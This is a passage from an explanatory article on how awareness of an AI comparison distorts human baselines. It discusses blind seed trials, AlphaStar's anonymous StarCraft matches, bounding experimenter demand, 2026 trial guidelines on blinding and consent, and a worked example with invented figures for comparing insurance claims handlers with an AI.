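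The open trial may overstate the seed's benefit because it includes any harvest that came from extra effort alone. The blind trial may understate it because farmers who are unsure which seed they have can't give good seed the extra care that would bring out its advantages. If effort increases the harvest, and does so more with good seed, the true benefit lies between 0.5 and 2.6 kg. The informed traditional group's poor harvest suggests that it is near the lower figure.

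The results are less secure than they look in the table. Bulte and colleagues had no harvest figures for 260 of the 583 households, and 163 households never planted the seed. In *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, a World Bank blog post about an earlier version of the paper, the economist Berk Özler counted households without a harvest as zero. This removed the difference between the two traditional groups, which came out at 3.52 kg and 3.51 kg. A similar calculation in the published paper leaves a 17% gap, which chance could explain. Even without the zeros, the p-value for the 2.2 kg difference is 0.06.

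Özler also doubted that the blinding had worked. Modern seed in the local market is coated with a purple protective powder, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed with it too, and farmers may have assumed that all the seed was modern. Bulte and colleagues told farmers that they could not identify the seed by its colour, and 96% of those in the blind trial said they did not know which kind they had. But they could still have had a strong suspicion. If most suspected they had modern seed, that would explain why both blind groups did as well as the farmers who knew they had it.

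A four-group AI trial would give two groups the real system and two groups a sham, and would tell one group in each pair which it had while keeping the other blind. The Sichuan colonoscopy trial had only the two blind groups. Even a blind control group does not give a fully undisturbed baseline, because its members may rely on help that the sham does not provide.

The design needs twice as many groups and a believable dummy, which limits it to a few kinds of system. Bulte and colleagues knew of only one other double-blind trial outside drug studies, which tested water filters in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Researchers should also ask participants which version they think they had. In simulations, Bang (2016) found the least bias when participants guessed at random or tended to believe they had the real treatment (*Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*).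 If doctors in both groups believe the AI is on, that belief affects both groups alike, even though it is wrong for the group with the dummy.

### Anonymous opponents

When people play against an AI, researchers can hide which opponent is the AI. In 2019 DeepMind tested its program AlphaStar on the public servers of *StarCraft II*, a real-time strategy game. According to an announcement by Blizzard, the game's publisher, players chose whether to take part but did not know which matches were against AlphaStar. Wins and losses counted towards players' ratings as usual. Vice reported that the anonymity was meant to stop people from tailoring their strategies to AlphaStar.

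DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. The human baseline is unusually good because the players had earned their ratings almost entirely against one another, in games they cared about. Anonymity mainly protected AlphaStar's rating. If opponents had recognised AlphaStar and prepared tricks against it, its rating could have fallen even though the players' ratings stayed much the same.

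The disguise was imperfect. Scientific American reported that after 50 games some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays showed actions that would be extremely hard for a human. DeepMind then changed its methods to keep the trial blind. Players who had opted in also knew that any opponent might be AlphaStar. In Farjam and Kirchkamp's asset market, a similar possibility seemed enough to change how people traded.

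This design removes most of the information effect but leaves the opponent effect. It cannot measure the size of the information effect because no group knew when it was facing AlphaStar. To measure that, DeepMind would have needed a second set of matches that displayed the program's name. The design also requires a platform where strangers already play each other and enough willing players to give the AI opponents.

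### Pushing people in both directions

When everyone already knows about the AI and there are no earlier records, researchers can try to find the limits of the shift by deliberately making it larger. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) developed this method in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* to deal with participants who do what they think the experimenter wants. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, they told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to work, invest or give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If the push in each direction is stronger than whatever was already influencing people, their undisturbed behaviour must lie between the two results.

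Across 11 standard tasks, this interval averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A stronger wording, which told people they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less than usual, widened it to 0.6. The method can also test a difference between two groups. When de Quidt and colleagues measured how much more people worked for performance pay, the uncertainty under the milder wording was only about 11% of the effect, and even the shifts produced by the stronger wording were too small to account for the effect.

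To apply this to a human baseline, researchers could tell everyone about the AI and then randomly split them into two groups. They would tell one group that they expect people who read these instructions to score higher than usual, and the other that they expect lower scores. Suppose the groups average 74% and 69%. If the undisturbed baseline is anywhere in that range, a model that scores 76% is ahead, but one that scores 72% could be ahead or behind.

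The method's main weakness here is that rivalry with an AI is a different motive from wanting to please a researcher. Milder wording had almost no effect on how hard people worked at a task without performance pay. In an AI study, a similarly narrow interval might mean that the baseline is reliable or, equally, that the wording influenced people less than their wish to beat the machine. The method also assumes that people don't defy the researcher. De Quidt and colleagues found good support for that among online participants, but employees who fear for their jobs might do the opposite of what management says it expects. The stronger wording is the better choice for employees, even though it leaves more comparisons undecided.

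### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

The 2026 guidelines list compensatory rivalry, resentful demoralization and the excitement of using a new tool among the threats to an AI trial. They advise researchers to look for differences in motivation between the groups, but none of the 33 recommendations tells researchers to randomly vary what participants know about the comparison. Researchers could therefore follow all of them and still not know how much the control group had reacted. The guidelines also cover only trials that compare people with and without AI, so they don't apply directly to benchmarks. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

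Under the guidelines, researchers should report separately whether they blinded the participants, the staff who run the study, the people who grade the results and those who analyse the data. This matters because researchers can often blind graders and analysts even when participants can tell whether they have a chatbot. Graders should receive the work in random order, without details that reveal its source.

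For effort, the guidelines recommend logging start and finish times, active and idle time, how often people revise their work, and mouse and keyboard activity. They also recommend reporting results with and without an adjustment for time spent. Researchers should use the unadjusted result for d. If hearing about the AI makes people spend longer on each question, adjusting for time would hide part of the shift they want to measure.

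Logs can also miss effort altogether. Bulte and colleagues recorded farmers' labour, soil, plot size and use of fertiliser or pesticide, but adjusting for all of these hardly reduced the effect of knowing the variety. Keystrokes may be an equally poor measure of how carefully someone reads a question. Participants should also know that researchers are logging their work, and this knowledge may make them work harder or change how they use the AI, as it did for the freelancers in Almog's experiment.

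### Consent and concealment

Most of these designs involve withholding information from participants, but they don't require lying. In the blind trial, Bulte and colleagues' field workers truthfully told farmers that their seed could be either type, that trials had shown the improved type to be more productive, and that the field workers themselves did not know which type was in the bag. By contrast, Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that invented results came from real AI programs. A researcher can leave out the AI comparison by saying "we are studying how accurately people answer these questions", but it would be false to say "this study has nothing to do with AI".

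Withholding the comparison can still be serious, because some people would refuse to help test a system that might replace them. They can't make that choice if the consent form doesn't mention it. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should tell participants about any AI involvement and about the logging of their work. Any deception needs an ethics board's approval and a debriefing, in which the researchers explain afterwards what they concealed and why. Researchers who plan to mention the AI only at the end should first ask the board whether that counts as deception. One honest compromise is to say on the consent form that some details of the study's purpose will come later.

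The debriefing should wait until everyone has finished, or early participants may tell later ones what they learned. It should also let people withdraw their data. Withdrawals can bias the baseline, but only slightly if they are rare. If 5% of people withdraw and they scored 10 points below the rest, the average rises by half a point.

In drug trials, American regulators and ethics committees require researchers to tell patients their chance of receiving the treatment. The stated-chance design already meets that standard. The bounding method can also be truthful, since researchers really do expect their instructions to raise or lower scores, as they tell participants. The guidelines also suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the study. Promising this at the start is fair and might also reduce demoralization.

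Employees are less free to refuse a request than paid volunteers, because refusing an employer can hurt them at work. Many countries regulate what employers may record about their staff and what they must tell them, and records kept for one purpose may not be available for another. An employer should therefore check the law and consult staff representatives before using old records to judge a possible replacement. It should also promise not to use the results to set quotas or discipline individuals. This protects the staff and, if they believe the promise, removes much of their reason to hold back.

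### Comparing claims handlers with an AI

Suppose an insurer has 600 claims handlers in 60 teams of ten and wants to know whether an AI would decide claims more accurately. All the figures that follow are invented. The insurer has records of past decisions and hasn't yet mentioned the AI to its staff, so it can combine the first two designs. A sham system would serve no purpose, because the AI isn't going to help the handlers, and telling them the chance that they will be compared with it would put all 600 on alert.

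With the agreement of staff representatives, the firm first tells everyone that it reviews closed claims to check quality and to test new procedures and software. It then randomly chooses 30 teams and tells them that it will compare their decisions over the next two months with an AI's. The other 30 teams are told about the comparison only after the two months. The AI decides the same claims in the background, as in a shadow trial.

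Afterwards, senior assessors mark 100 decisions from each team during the trial and 100 from the two months before it. They don't know which team or period a decision came from, or whether the AI made it. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Informed teams | 80% | 85% |
| Uninformed teams | 81% | 82% |
| AI, on either group's claims | Not tested | 84% |

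If the firm had simply announced the comparison to everyone, it would probably have seen something like the informed teams' 85% and concluded that its staff were slightly better than the AI. But accuracy rose by 5 points in the informed teams and by 1 point in the others. The shift from knowing about the comparison is therefore

d = (85 − 80) − (82 − 81) = 4 points,

and the corrected baseline for the informed teams is 85 − 4 = 81%. The AI is 3 points ahead of them instead of 1 point behind. The uninformed teams provide a check, because their 82% needs no correction, and the AI beats that too.

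Each percentage for the handlers comes from 3,000 decisions, so the 95% interval for d runs from about 1 to 7 points. The interval for the AI's corrected lead runs from just above zero to about 6 points. Both intervals would be wider if teams' accuracy also drifted for other reasons. Even this precision would require 2,000 hours to mark the handlers' 12,000 decisions at ten minutes each, plus the time to mark the AI's decisions where they differ from the handlers'.

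If uninformed handlers heard about the comparison from colleagues, the correction would be too small. Suppose a quarter of them had heard and reacted as strongly as the informed handlers. The measured 4 points would then be three quarters of the true shift, which would be 5.3 points, and the baseline would be 79.7%. The firm should ask the uninformed teams at the end what they had heard. It should also check whether informed handlers passed difficult claims to colleagues, which would raise their accuracy without improving their decisions. The claims system probably already records transfers and the time spent on each claim, so neither check needs new monitoring.

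The corrected baseline is the informed teams' earlier 80% plus the 1-point rise among the uninformed teams, so it doesn't depend on the informed teams' score during the trial. A firm that needed only a baseline could have kept all 60 teams uninformed until the end. The informed teams are useful because they show how much to correct later comparisons, when every team knows it is being compared with the AI. If a new version of the AI scores 87% next year and the handlers score 86%, subtracting the same 4 points from the handlers' score would put the AI ahead by 5 points instead of 1.

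That correction assumes that the handlers still react as strongly a year later, which they may not. In Tanzania, 58% of farmers with modern seed said their harvest was no better than the year before, and Bulte and colleagues expected such farmers to put less into the crop next time. The insurer could avoid the problem by testing the new version on the old claims, which handlers decided before the announcement. The staff's feelings about the AI would not affect this baseline, but it would slowly go out of date as the firm's policies and mix of claims change.
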